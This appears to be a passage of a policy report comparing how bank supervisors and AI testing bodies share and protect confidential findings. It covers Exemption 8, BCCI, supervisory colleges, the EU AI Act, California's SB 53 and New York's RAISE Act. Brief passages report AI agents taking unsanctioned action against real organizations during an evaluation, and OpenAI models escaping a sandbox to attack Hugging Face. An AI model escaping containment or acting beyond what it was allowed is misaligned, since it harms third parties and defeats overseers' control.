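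The first argument for one is that Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, may not protect some pages, including attacks that the inspectors devised themselves and notes of what employees told them. Employees who expect to read their words in a newspaper will be more guarded, and in AI a few people may be the only ones who know how a safeguard fails. A foreign testing body might also want a firmer promise of confidentiality than an American agency can now give. Bank regulators can cite a 2006 statute that protects certain information they receive from foreign supervisors.

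Wright's doubts about secrecy currently apply less to AI. He assumed an examiner who could force a bank to cooperate, but American testing of AI models is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can show less. This argument for secrecy would be weaker if Congress made inspection compulsory.

One argument against a new exemption for AI inspection findings is that the main reason for the bank exemption hardly applies to them. Even a false rumor can ruin a bank, because depositors who withdraw first are better off than those who wait. Customers who leave an AI developer after reading about a failed safeguard don't set off the same kind of panic, and they may be right to leave. An exemption as broad as the banks' would also hide inspectors' mistakes. If the Senate had not published the emails of JPMorgan's examiners, Exemption 8 would have given their agency a strong ground for refusing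 to release them to a journalist.

The evidence that publication silences people is also thin. In the HSBC case, it consists of predictions from officials and a bank that all wanted the report kept secret. The courts never released the report, so nobody could see whether the predictions came true.

On balance, a narrow law looks better than a copy of Exemption 8. It could protect interview notes and material from foreign partners, along with the working attacks, security plans and training methods that most need protection, and leave the inspectors' conclusions open to FOIA requests. If agencies were to apply the law through Exemption 3, Congress should write the foreseeable-harm test into it. Leopold's suit has been slow, but because of that test the government had to give evidence and a judge had to read the report.

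Congress has already limited Exemption 8 once. Under a 1991 law, when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum, the regulator's inspector general must review what went wrong. The agency must release that review to anyone who asks and may not use Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank, though it must protect customers' identities. An AI law could require the same after a serious incident involving an inspected model, so that the public would learn what the inspectors knew and when.

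## Supervisory colleges: how bank regulators share findings across borders

A British regulator's objections could affect an American lawsuit over HSBC because supervisors in many countries oversee the bank and depend on each other's reports. They now exchange much of this information through supervisory colleges, standing groups of the authorities that supervise one international bank. Inspectors would face a similar problem with an AI developer that sells the same model around the world.

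### One bank, several supervisors

A bank operates abroad through branches, which are part of the bank, or subsidiaries, which are separate companies it owns. The home supervisor, in the parent bank's country, oversees the whole group, which is called consolidated supervision. Host supervisors each oversee the part in their own country. A host knows the local market and can question local managers, but it may not know whether the parent could cover a large local loss. The home supervisor can judge that only if the hosts tell it what the group is doing abroad.

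The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets out how colleges should work in *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). The home supervisor chooses the members, sets the agenda, circulates the papers and records what everyone agreed to do. Colleges mostly don't make decisions, and each member keeps its own legal powers and duties. In the European Union, though, supervisors jointly decide how much capital and ready cash a bank must hold.

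Many colleges have two tiers because, as the Basel Committee acknowledges, members of a large college may share less. A core college contains the few supervisors, sometimes only two, responsible for the group's main risks. A universal college is wider, though it may still leave out some host supervisors. Core members see more detail, and some material, such as the bank's capital plans, may be shared only with them. The wider membership hears mostly about the bank's general risks and how each authority supervises it.

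Choosing a college's core members is awkward because a bank can be very important to a country where it does little of its business. A subsidiary might bring in one percent of a group's business and hold a third of a small country's deposits. The home supervisor makes the choice, but the 2014 principles ask it to take the bank's local importance into account and to explain itself to any host supervisor that asks why it was left out.

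College members may exchange inspectors' significant findings, stress-test results, assessments of money-laundering controls and highlights of the bank's internal audits. Core colleges for the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year, and members use calls, letters and secure websites between meetings. One home supervisor sends the host supervisors a quarterly newsletter.

For the largest banks, a separate crisis management group plans for failure. It takes over from the college when the bank may no longer be viable. The principles leave the timing of this handover unclear, and the home supervisor decides when to make it. A host that belongs to the college but not to the crisis group can therefore have less access as the bank's condition worsens. The home supervisor should keep such hosts informed, as far as the law allows, if a failure would seriously affect them.

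### BCCI, the bank without a home supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries when regulators closed it in July 1991. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one chartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. The group's largest concentration of local deposits was in Britain. Luxembourg law did not subject holding companies to supervision, so no authority was responsible for the whole group, as three Federal Reserve officials told Congress that September (Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*).

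Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college in 1988 to fill the gap, and Hong Kong joined a year later. From June 1990 they discussed splitting BCCI into three banks, based in Britain, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, so that separate authorities could supervise them properly. The plan was sensible given the problem they could see, but BCCI's accounts were false.

The Federal Reserve was meanwhile investigating whether BCCI secretly controlled First American, an American banking group, and asked the authorities in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands to check. Luxembourg replied in 1990 that it would investigate but was having trouble getting the information, and the Cayman regulators said they had no relevant records. American agencies also withheld information from each other. The Internal Revenue Service would not give the Federal Reserve its report on BCCI, citing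 grand jury secrecy and the safety of witnesses.

Much of the useful help came from a local prosecutor. In June 1990 the Federal Reserve agreed to share information with the Manhattan district attorney. That fall, acting on his information, the Fed demanded to see a report at BCCI's London offices. BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, refused at first. The report confirmed that BCCI had made more than $1 billion of loans secured on shares in First American's parent company, and that the borrowers were not repaying them.

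In early 1991 the Bank of England commissioned its own report on BCCI from Price Waterhouse. The report, which arrived in late June, described massive fraud. According to *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England then consulted "certain other BCCI supervisors", and they agreed to act together. On July 5 Luxembourg's regulator told every country with a branch of BCCI's Luxembourg bank what it and Britain had done, and asked them to do the same. Host countries that hadn't been consulted seem to have heard only then. By the next day 18 governments had closed or restricted BCCI's offices, and by the end of the month 44 had closed them.

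More sharing might not have been enough to prevent this. Supervisors who exchanged BCCI's figures would have put together a false picture of the group, since the bank had invented some of those figures. Someone needed the authority to examine the whole group at once. The United States came through fairly well because federal and state regulators had already forced BCCI to shrink there. The Federal Reserve had issued an order against the bank in 1989 even though some foreign and state regulators worried about the effect. When BCCI closed, its American offices owed outsiders only about $17 million. Corrigan and colleagues were defending their own agency, but that figure supports their account. Elsewhere, the liquidators warned creditors that they might recover less than ten cents on the dollar unless BCCI's main shareholders contributed.

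Britain asked a judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how regulators had supervised BCCI. He took evidence in private, partly to encourage witnesses to speak. The government then published his full report without its appendices, according to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament's debates. The public could therefore read his conclusions but not all the confidential material behind them.

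### A memorandum, clause by clause

College members usually rely on memoranda of understanding between pairs of authorities. For example, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks in the euro area, has a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in its state, including offices of European banks. By comparison, the *Cooperation Arrangement Concerning the Resolution of Insured Depository Institutions* (2017) covers failing banks. It is between the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles bank failures in the euro area, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which does so in the United States.

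The ECB and New York exchange information to help each other supervise banks that operate in both places. An authority requesting information must describe the facts behind its request and explain which of its supervisory tasks the information would serve.

Each authority should promptly report, without being asked, any event that could seriously harm a bank's operations in the other's territory, and should try to warn the other immediately of a coming crisis. Most requests for information are made in writing, but an official may make an urgent request by telephone and confirm it in writing within five working days. Each authority discloses fines and other penalties that are not public only if the other asks.

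**Permitted use.** The recipient may use confidential information only for "lawful supervisory purposes". That would exclude transfers like the American tax agency giving addresses to immigration officers. The FDIC's narrower agreement allows use only to plan for and deal with bank failures.

EU law lets the ECB sign an information-sharing agreement only if the other authority's confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's. The Basel Committee advises supervisors to also consider whether the other authority can protect information in practice, given its record and the credibility of its country's courts and politics. The New York agreement requires everyone with access, including outside contractors, to be under a duty of secrecy.

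The recipient needs the originating agency's written consent before it gives the information to anyone else, and the agency can refuse or attach conditions. This is called originator control, but the ECB and New York consented to many transfers in advance. The ECB may send New York's information to 21 national supervisors, and New York may send the ECB's to the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the FDIC. These bodies may receive it only if they need it to supervise the bank concerned and promise not to pass it on without permission unless the law compels them to. The sender reports these transfers monthly, after making them.

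A file from the New York regulator can therefore reach 21 more authorities before the regulator learns that it has been shared. That count excludes national officials who work on the ECB's supervisory teams, because the agreement treats them as ECB staff. They can read the file without any transfer, much as evaluators borrowed from other US agencies can learn an AI test result by helping with the test.

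If a court or legislature demands shared information, the agency that received it must tell the agency that supplied it, as far as the law allows, and explain who wants the information and how they would protect it. If the supplying agency objects, the recipient takes reasonable steps to resist, such as challenging the demand in court or warning whoever made it that disclosure could discourage future sharing. The FDIC made a similar promise to the Single Resolution Board, but added in a footnote that a subpoena may forbid it even to reveal that the subpoena exists.

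Either side can refuse a request because of its own law, the public interest, an ongoing investigation or a staff shortage. It should give its reasons where practicable. The FDIC's agreement also allows refusal on national security grounds.

### The American statute

In December 1991, five months after BCCI closed, Congress expressly allowed federal bank regulators to share findings with foreign supervisors. Under *Cooperation with foreign supervisors* in the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve Board, the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC may give a foreign bank supervisor what they learn from examinations, whatever other laws say. The agency must decide that disclosure is appropriate and won't prejudice U.S. interests. The FDIC's rule is a little stricter because disclosure must be appropriate specifically for bank supervision or regulation (eCFR's *Disclosure of supervisory information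 to foreign supervisors*).

Where necessary, the agency must also get the foreign authority to agree to keep the information confidential. But the foreign authority need only promise to do so "to the extent possible under applicable law", so its own courts and parliament could still demand disclosure.

In 2006 Congress added protection for information that federal bank regulators receive from foreign supervisors. Nobody can compel a regulator to disclose this information if the foreign supervisor stated in writing, and in good faith, that public disclosure would break its own laws, and if the information came under a memorandum or the regulator's own established procedures. The provision counts as an Exemption 3 statute, so the regulator can also refuse FOIA requests for the information without having to foresee any harm from disclosure.

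There are two exceptions. The agency can't use the law to withhold information from an authorized congressional committee, and it must still obey a federal court's order in a case that it or the US government brought. A foreign supervisor that sends a sensitive report to the agency therefore has good protection against journalists and private litigants but very little against a Senate investigation like the one into JPMorgan's London trades.

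The statute protects only the federal bank regulators. It doesn't cover the New York department, which relies on state law, or the Justice Department, which holds the HSBC monitor's report. It also doesn't cover the Commerce Department's AI testing center. If a foreign partner sent the center a confidential finding, the center would need another legal ground for withholding it.

### Why bad news can arrive late

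Host supervisors often complain that home supervisors hold back bad news when it matters most. Sharing carries little risk for the home supervisor while a bank is healthy. Once the bank is in trouble, a leak could lead depositors and lenders to withdraw their money, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The Bank for International Settlements study also raises the concern that people connected with the failing bank could use early information to gain an unfair advantage over its other creditors.

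A home supervisor also has to consider what an honest host would do with the warning. When a foreign bank fails, the United States treats its American branch as a separate entity and pays that branch's creditors first from the bank's American assets. Britain and Luxembourg, at least when the study appeared, put the whole bank into one liquidation in which creditors from anywhere could claim.

Suppose a failing bank has $50 million left and owes $100 million, including $40 million to creditors of its American branch. If everyone shared equally, each creditor would get 50 cents on the dollar. But if an American supervisor learned of the trouble early and made the bank move $40 million into the branch, the branch's creditors could recover everything and the others would get about 17 cents on the dollar. The supervisor would be doing its duty to local depositors, but it might also cause the collapse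 of a bank that could have survived. The study recognized this as a danger of overly protective measures.

These are good reasons for a home supervisor to keep quiet for a few days while it prepares a rescue or an orderly closure, but weaker reasons to keep quiet for months, because a host that hears late can't protect its depositors or prepare to close the local offices at the same time as everyone else. A host that expects to hear late may also demand in advance that the bank keep more money in its country, which leaves the group less money to move where it is needed.

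Regulators had exchanged information for decades, but they turned many of those arrangements into formal colleges only in the years just before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee. The FDIC signed its memorandum with Britain's Financial Services Authority on June 25, 2008, less than three months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed (FDIC, 2008). International principles for cooperation in a crisis followed in April 2009, and governments developed the crisis management groups from them. The Basel Committee issued principles for colleges in 2010 and revised them in 2014, partly to reflect "more realistic expectations" of how colleges work.

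A crisis can also require decisions well before a college's next scheduled meeting. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse within days of a sharp loss of confidence in the bank. Both banks had large businesses abroad, so the Swiss needed to coordinate with foreign authorities, but each person they told about a possible rescue could have set off more withdrawals. An annual meeting can help in such a crisis mainly by ensuring that officials already know whom to call and whom they trust.

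### What a memorandum cannot do

The New York agreement is, by its own terms, a statement of intent. It creates no enforceable rights for either authority or anyone else, so a bank whose secrets leaked would have no claim under it. Neither authority can be held liable for how it carries out the agreement. If they disagree about what the agreement means, they consult each other. Either can leave on 30 days' notice but must keep protecting the information it has already received.

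This weakness is deliberate. EU law requires European authorities to conclude non-binding arrangements for bank crises, and the European Banking Authority's *Framework Cooperation Arrangement* with five American agencies says it doesn't modify or override any law. The Basel Committee warns that a memorandum with too much detail can make it harder for supervisors to talk to each other. Officials would probably share less if a court could award damages for a mistake made on a phone call.

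Authorities still have a reason to keep their promises, because they will need each other again. An agency that lets a partner's report leak may get a less detailed one next time, or none. In the HSBC case the British regulator made this threat openly. The threat works best between authorities that each have something the other wants. A small host authority with little to offer can't put the same pressure on a global bank's home supervisor, even though it may be the one that most needs that supervisor's warning.

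Authorities evidently think these arrangements are worth having. The Federal Reserve, the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC signed the European Central Bank's *Statement of Cooperation* (2020). The New York department has since made an agreement with the European Banking Authority on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. That agreement took effect on May 13, 2026 (PwC Legal's *Bridging the Atlantic on Stablecoins* (2026)).

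### A college for an AI developer

Choosing members would be harder for an AI college. A developer can sell a model in a country where it has no office or staff, so nearly every government could call itself a host. It would make more sense to build the core from authorities that can act on a detailed finding, for example by retesting a repaired safeguard. The others could receive a short warning.

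Home supervisors would also have less reason to delay sharing AI findings than bank findings. When a bank fails, countries compete for its remaining money, but telling a British agency about a defeated safeguard does not in itself leave Americans less protected. The findings could still leak, and the home agency can reduce that risk by sending the working attack only to the college's core members. A college has little need for training methods, and an American official applying the bank statute's test could easily conclude that sharing them would prejudice US interests.

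A home government might still have a commercial motive to stay silent, since a host government that heard about the weakness could restrict the product. Members could limit this by agreeing in advance on when a warning is required. For example, the home agency might have to warn every member within a day of confirming a working attack on a model already on sale, and record when it did so. The promise would be no more enforceable than a bank supervisor's, but the other members could see when the agency had broken it. They would also need quicker notice of onward transfers than the ECB and New York give each other, because an attacker could use a leaked attack long before a monthly report arrived.

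American law would need to change too. Congress could give an AI inspectorate the same permission to share findings abroad that bank regulators have, along with the 2006 protection for information that foreign partners send back. It should keep the exception for congressional committees, since a college made up entirely of executive agencies could otherwise hide its mistakes from all the legislatures involved.

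## Rules for passing on AI findings in Britain, the European Union and California

Some governments already have rules for passing on what they learn about AI models, though nobody has set up a supervisory college for AI developers. Britain and the United States use a memorandum between their testing institutes, the European Union has a regulation, and California has a state law.

### The memorandum between the two institutes

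On April 1, 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' new AI safety institutes, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK government published a summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

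The word "contracts" is the only published sign that a developer has a say in this sharing. Neither government has published a rule requiring a developer's consent before one institute shares its results with the other. But an institute would have to respect an agreement with a developer that forbids disclosure to third parties. Whether consent is needed therefore seems to depend on what each company negotiated before testing began, and outsiders can't check because most of those agreements are unpublished.

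A company can also avoid the question by dealing with both institutes. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and NIST announced the results. The tests are good evidence that companies will accept two testers. But because the developers knew from the start that both governments would see the models, the tests are weak evidence of whether a company would let one tester forward its file to the other.

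Staff exchanges complicate the rules for passing on findings. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges" as well as information-sharing. A British tester who spends six months in Washington would learn results by working there and take that knowledge home.

The published summary also has no third-party rule to stop the receiving institute from passing a finding to the rest of its own government. This matters in Britain because the institute has close ties to other parts of the state. Transformer reported that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director in September 2025. These links make it more likely that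 somebody in government will act on a finding. But an American developer that prefers a civilian tester to the NSA might be surprised at how close its results could come to a foreign signals intelligence agency. There is no public evidence that the British institute has passed on a developer's secrets against its wishes.

### Kimi K3, a test with few secrets

The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026. Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) describes two tests of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

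The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

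The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it.

The two governments evidently agreed on methods, results and wording within a week, which is useful and much faster than most exchanges between bank supervisors. But they had few secrets to protect, because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later did so. A leaked draft would have revealed, a few days early, what any competent laboratory could soon measure for itself.

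The American models in the comparison were more sensitive. The institutes tested the closed ones with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. In the written findings, they gave most of those results as averages and named none of the American models. Averages are a sensible way to publish results from confidential tests, because they show how far behind Kimi K3 was without revealing which American model is best at breaking into browsers. The institutes do not explain in the assessment whether they exchanged the underlying scores or each measured them separately.

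### What the wider network shares

Britain and the United States also belong to a network of government testing bodies that Raimondo announced in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, the British institute, members met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation and unsolved problems in measuring AI. The members share methods, but there is no public sign that they exchange confidential findings about particular companies.

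Pressure to share findings with allied governments may grow. In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wanted to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and that many governments hoped to "learn some of the lessons". Britain can freely teach others how it tests models, but Anthropic's agreement with the institute might forbid sharing the detailed results on Mythos.

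Developers will also want to know how careful each tester is, because a testing body can lose control of models as well as documents. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It deserves credit for publishing an incident report.

### Confidentiality in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes confidentiality a legal duty. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check most of the AI products built on those models.

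Article 78 of the EU AI Act applies to the Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or exercise their powers. They must secure that data and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

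The deletion rule is unusual among the arrangements for sharing AI findings. An agency that has deleted a training recipe can't leak it, and a new government can't use it for another purpose. But legislators or a court may later want to know what the inspectors saw, so agencies would do well to keep their own conclusions and a list of what they deleted.

Findings can travel through several channels:

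- **To a national authority.** Suppose a German authority is investigating a hiring tool built on an American model and can't get the information it needs about the model. Under the EU AI Act's Article 75, on market surveillance and control of AI systems, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, and the German authority must then keep it confidential.
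- **To other EU governments, as a warning.** The confidentiality duty doesn't affect the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. It also doesn't override duties to provide information under national criminal law.
- **To regulators outside the EU.** The Commission and member states may share confidential information where necessary with countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. An American inspectorate would need such an arrangement before it could receive a European file.

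None of these transfers requires the developer's consent. Even the originating agency has less control than a bank supervisor does. Article 78 requires consultation before anyone discloses certain information that authorities have exchanged in confidence. On its most natural reading, this applies only to high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use, and only when disclosure would endanger public and national security. The authority that supplied the information and the body using the system must both have a chance to object, but Article 78 gives neither a veto.

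Under another security rule, police and immigration authorities that develop high-risk systems themselves keep the technical documentation on their own premises. Market surveillance staff may see it or obtain a copy immediately on request, but only if they hold the right security clearance. Private developers have no equivalent right, although keeping documents on site would be at least as useful for protecting their training methods.

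An article from Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the Act favors trade secrecy over scrutiny in practice, and that regulators should instead get access on confidential but enforceable terms. The worry is reasonable, because a company can delay an investigation by disputing whether each document is "strictly necessary". But Article 78 also lists effective inspections among the interests that confidentiality must protect, which gives regulators a good answer to a company that uses secrecy to avoid inspection. The criticism is stronger when it comes to public access, since Article 78 doesn't require authorities to publish a summary of their findings.

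### What changed in August 2026

Article 78's confidentiality duty had applied for a year when the Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The duty stayed the same, but the Commission could now obtain much more sensitive material. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

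A developer that must answer the AI Office can't withdraw after a leak, as it could from American testing. It therefore needs better protection against misuse, but Article 78 sets no penalty for an official who discloses a secret. The company would have to rely on the EU's staff rules, national secrecy laws or a claim for damages.

### California's two kinds of report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers write their own reports and send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law doesn't send inspectors into companies.

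The first kind of report covers critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering them. The report contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

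The second kind is a summary of any assessment of whether the company's internal use of its models could cause a catastrophe. Large developers send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

California's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, has different sharing rules for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The emergency office or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports, and reports from employees who warn about dangers at their company, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sending anything, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Only office staff with "a specific need to know" may have access to the internal-use summaries, and the law doesn't expressly permit sending them elsewhere.

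The distinction makes sense because an incident report may help another agency respond, whereas a competitor or a spy could learn from a summary of internal risks what a company's best unreleased model can do. But officials have wide discretion over incident reports. They can strongly consider a risk and still send the report, and they needn't tell the developer before or after. The law also doesn't restrict what a recipient may do with the report.

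All these reports are exempt from California's public records law when companies or employees submit them as the law provides. For incidents, the exemption covers reports submitted to the emergency office, so it doesn't clearly cover an urgent disclosure to a local police department, although the usual exemption for police investigations might. A state law also can't exempt a federal agency's copy from the federal FOIA. If California sent an incident report to a federal agency, that agency would need a federal exemption to withhold it, probably Exemption 4.

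The public will get a yearly report with anonymized and combined information about incidents the office has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on January 1, 2027. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers won't learn which models were involved. So few companies build such models that a description of an unusual incident could still identify the developer. The office may then have to choose between describing an incident usefully and keeping the developer anonymous.

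### An incident outside the law

Rules for sharing reports don't help if the government never receives a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that OpenAI didn't have to tell California about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

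State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED after the breach that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). His later view seems right, because an emergency office that hears of a dangerous failure only after it has hurt somebody can't warn other developers in time to prevent a similar one.

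In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) treat SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. They conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to work out how officials should sort it. In November a state agency went further, recommending wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopts these proposals, independent testers will hold far more detailed findings than the short statements SB 53 requires, and the state will need rules for sharing those findings too.

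### New York's version and the fight in Congress

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the reports, and the attorney general has created an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

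The office may pass reports or summaries to other bodies, taking into account factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. Under the law, as published by the New York State Senate, officials "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must. But New York expressly keeps a report exempt from its public records law after the office sends it to another government body. This exemption protects copies held by New York's own agencies, but it can't control what a federal agency or another state must release.

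New York's Department of Financial Services already exchanges bank findings with the European Central Bank, so it has experience with stricter conditions than the RAISE Act imposes. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could save money and keep reports out of ordinary email. The platform would not determine what each recipient may do with a report, so New York should attach written conditions before adding other states.

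Illinois will have a comparable law from 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls such mandatory transparency the right starting point. Many companies would rather follow one national law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bill to suspend state laws for three years. By July, Transformer judged that the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too much state law.

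The states' laws were still in force at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the industry had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, while Congress was considering a federal floor, a minimum that would normally let states require more.

California could stop receiving some reports even without a federal override. SB 53 lets the emergency office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule might then report only to the federal government, because SB 53 doesn't say that the federal rule must also require a copy for California. The state would be wise to require that copy.

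### The three arrangements side by side

| | UK–US memorandum | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can receive a finding** | The other institute | The Commission, national authorities, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | For incident reports: the legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies |
| **Developer's consent** | Only if its contract requires it | Not required | Not required |
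| **Permitted use** | No published limit | Authorities may request only what they need to assess risk or use their powers, and must delete it afterwards | No stated limit for recipients of incident reports |
| **Penalty for a leak** | None published | None in Article 78 | None in the reporting section |

The penalties fall mostly on developers rather than on the officials who receive their secrets. A large developer that breaks SB 53 risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as O'Melveny notes, and the Commission can fine developers far more. Other laws, including the US Trade Secrets Act, may punish a leak, but all three arrangements define developers' duties much more clearly than those of officials.

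California's weak limits matter less because the state asks for so little. A short statement that a safeguard failed doesn't contain the requests that defeated it, and an official who leaked it would mainly embarrass the company. The Commission can demand the whole technical record, so Europe has a greater need for a log of who opened each file and a rule that developers be told about every transfer. If California starts requiring independent tests, it will need both too.

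## Leaks from the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors

EU and California officials who leak an AI company's report face few penalties specific to such leaks. American bank supervisors can lose their careers or go to prison for misusing confidential information, yet it has left their agencies by telephone, by email and through a hacked account. Two of the best-documented cases involve monetary policy plans rather than bank examinations, but an examiner could have leaked findings in the same ways.

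### A telephone call with an analyst

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, met on September 12 and 13, 2012, and approved a new program of large bond purchases. The Federal Reserve planned to publish the minutes on October 4. The day before, Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sold policy intelligence to hedge funds and other investors, sent its clients a note by its analyst Regina Schleiger. According to ProPublica's *Leak at Federal Reserve Revealed Confidential Bond Buying Details*, which made the leak public, Schleiger predicted the "intense debate" that the minutes would describe. She also correctly told clients that the Fed would probably keep buying long-term bonds after December, which the minutes did not mention.

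About 60 people had access to the deliberations. The Fed had tightened its procedure for suspected leaks in January 2011, after critics complained that former officials were using their unusual access to the institution to sell information to clients. Under the new procedure, the committee's secretary and the Fed's general counsel inquired first, and the general counsel then decided whether the inspector general, the Fed's independent watchdog, should investigate further. The two officials' inquiry included a questionnaire and interviews with 60 employees, but they did not find a leaker.

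The inspector general's office learned of the leak from an anonymous tip in February 2013. When it asked for the final report of the first inquiry, officials refused because the report contained committee information that the office "was not entitled to receive", according to BloombergQuint's *New Fed Documents Raise Questions Over How 2012 Leak Was Handled*. The Fed's chair or the committee could have waived the confidentiality rule that kept the report from investigators, though it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. The general counsel and the secretary said that they had cooperated fully, and other documents contradict some of the office's complaints about delay. The office closed its investigation in December 2014, then reopened it three months later after an anonymous letter.

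By then the House Financial Services Committee had also asked for the names of people who had reported contact with Medley, and Janet Yellen, who had become the Fed's chair, responded in a letter (Yellen (2015)). She had met someone from the firm herself in June 2012, but wrote that she had conveyed nothing confidential, as Flaherty and Stephenson reported for Reuters. The committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, issued a subpoena later that month (The Washington Times (2015)). Yellen replied that handing over everything would jeopardize a criminal investigation, and described the refusal as a deferral until the investigation ended, according to Fox Business' *Fed* (2015). A criminal investigation can therefore delay a committee's access to records about a leak, even when the committee has issued a subpoena.

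Investigators eventually learned that Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, one of the Fed's 12 regional banks, had spoken to Schleiger by telephone the day before her note appeared. She already had a confidential detail about one of the policy options. Lacker did not decline to discuss it, and he later admitted that she could have taken this as confirmation, according to the statement quoted by Virginia Business.

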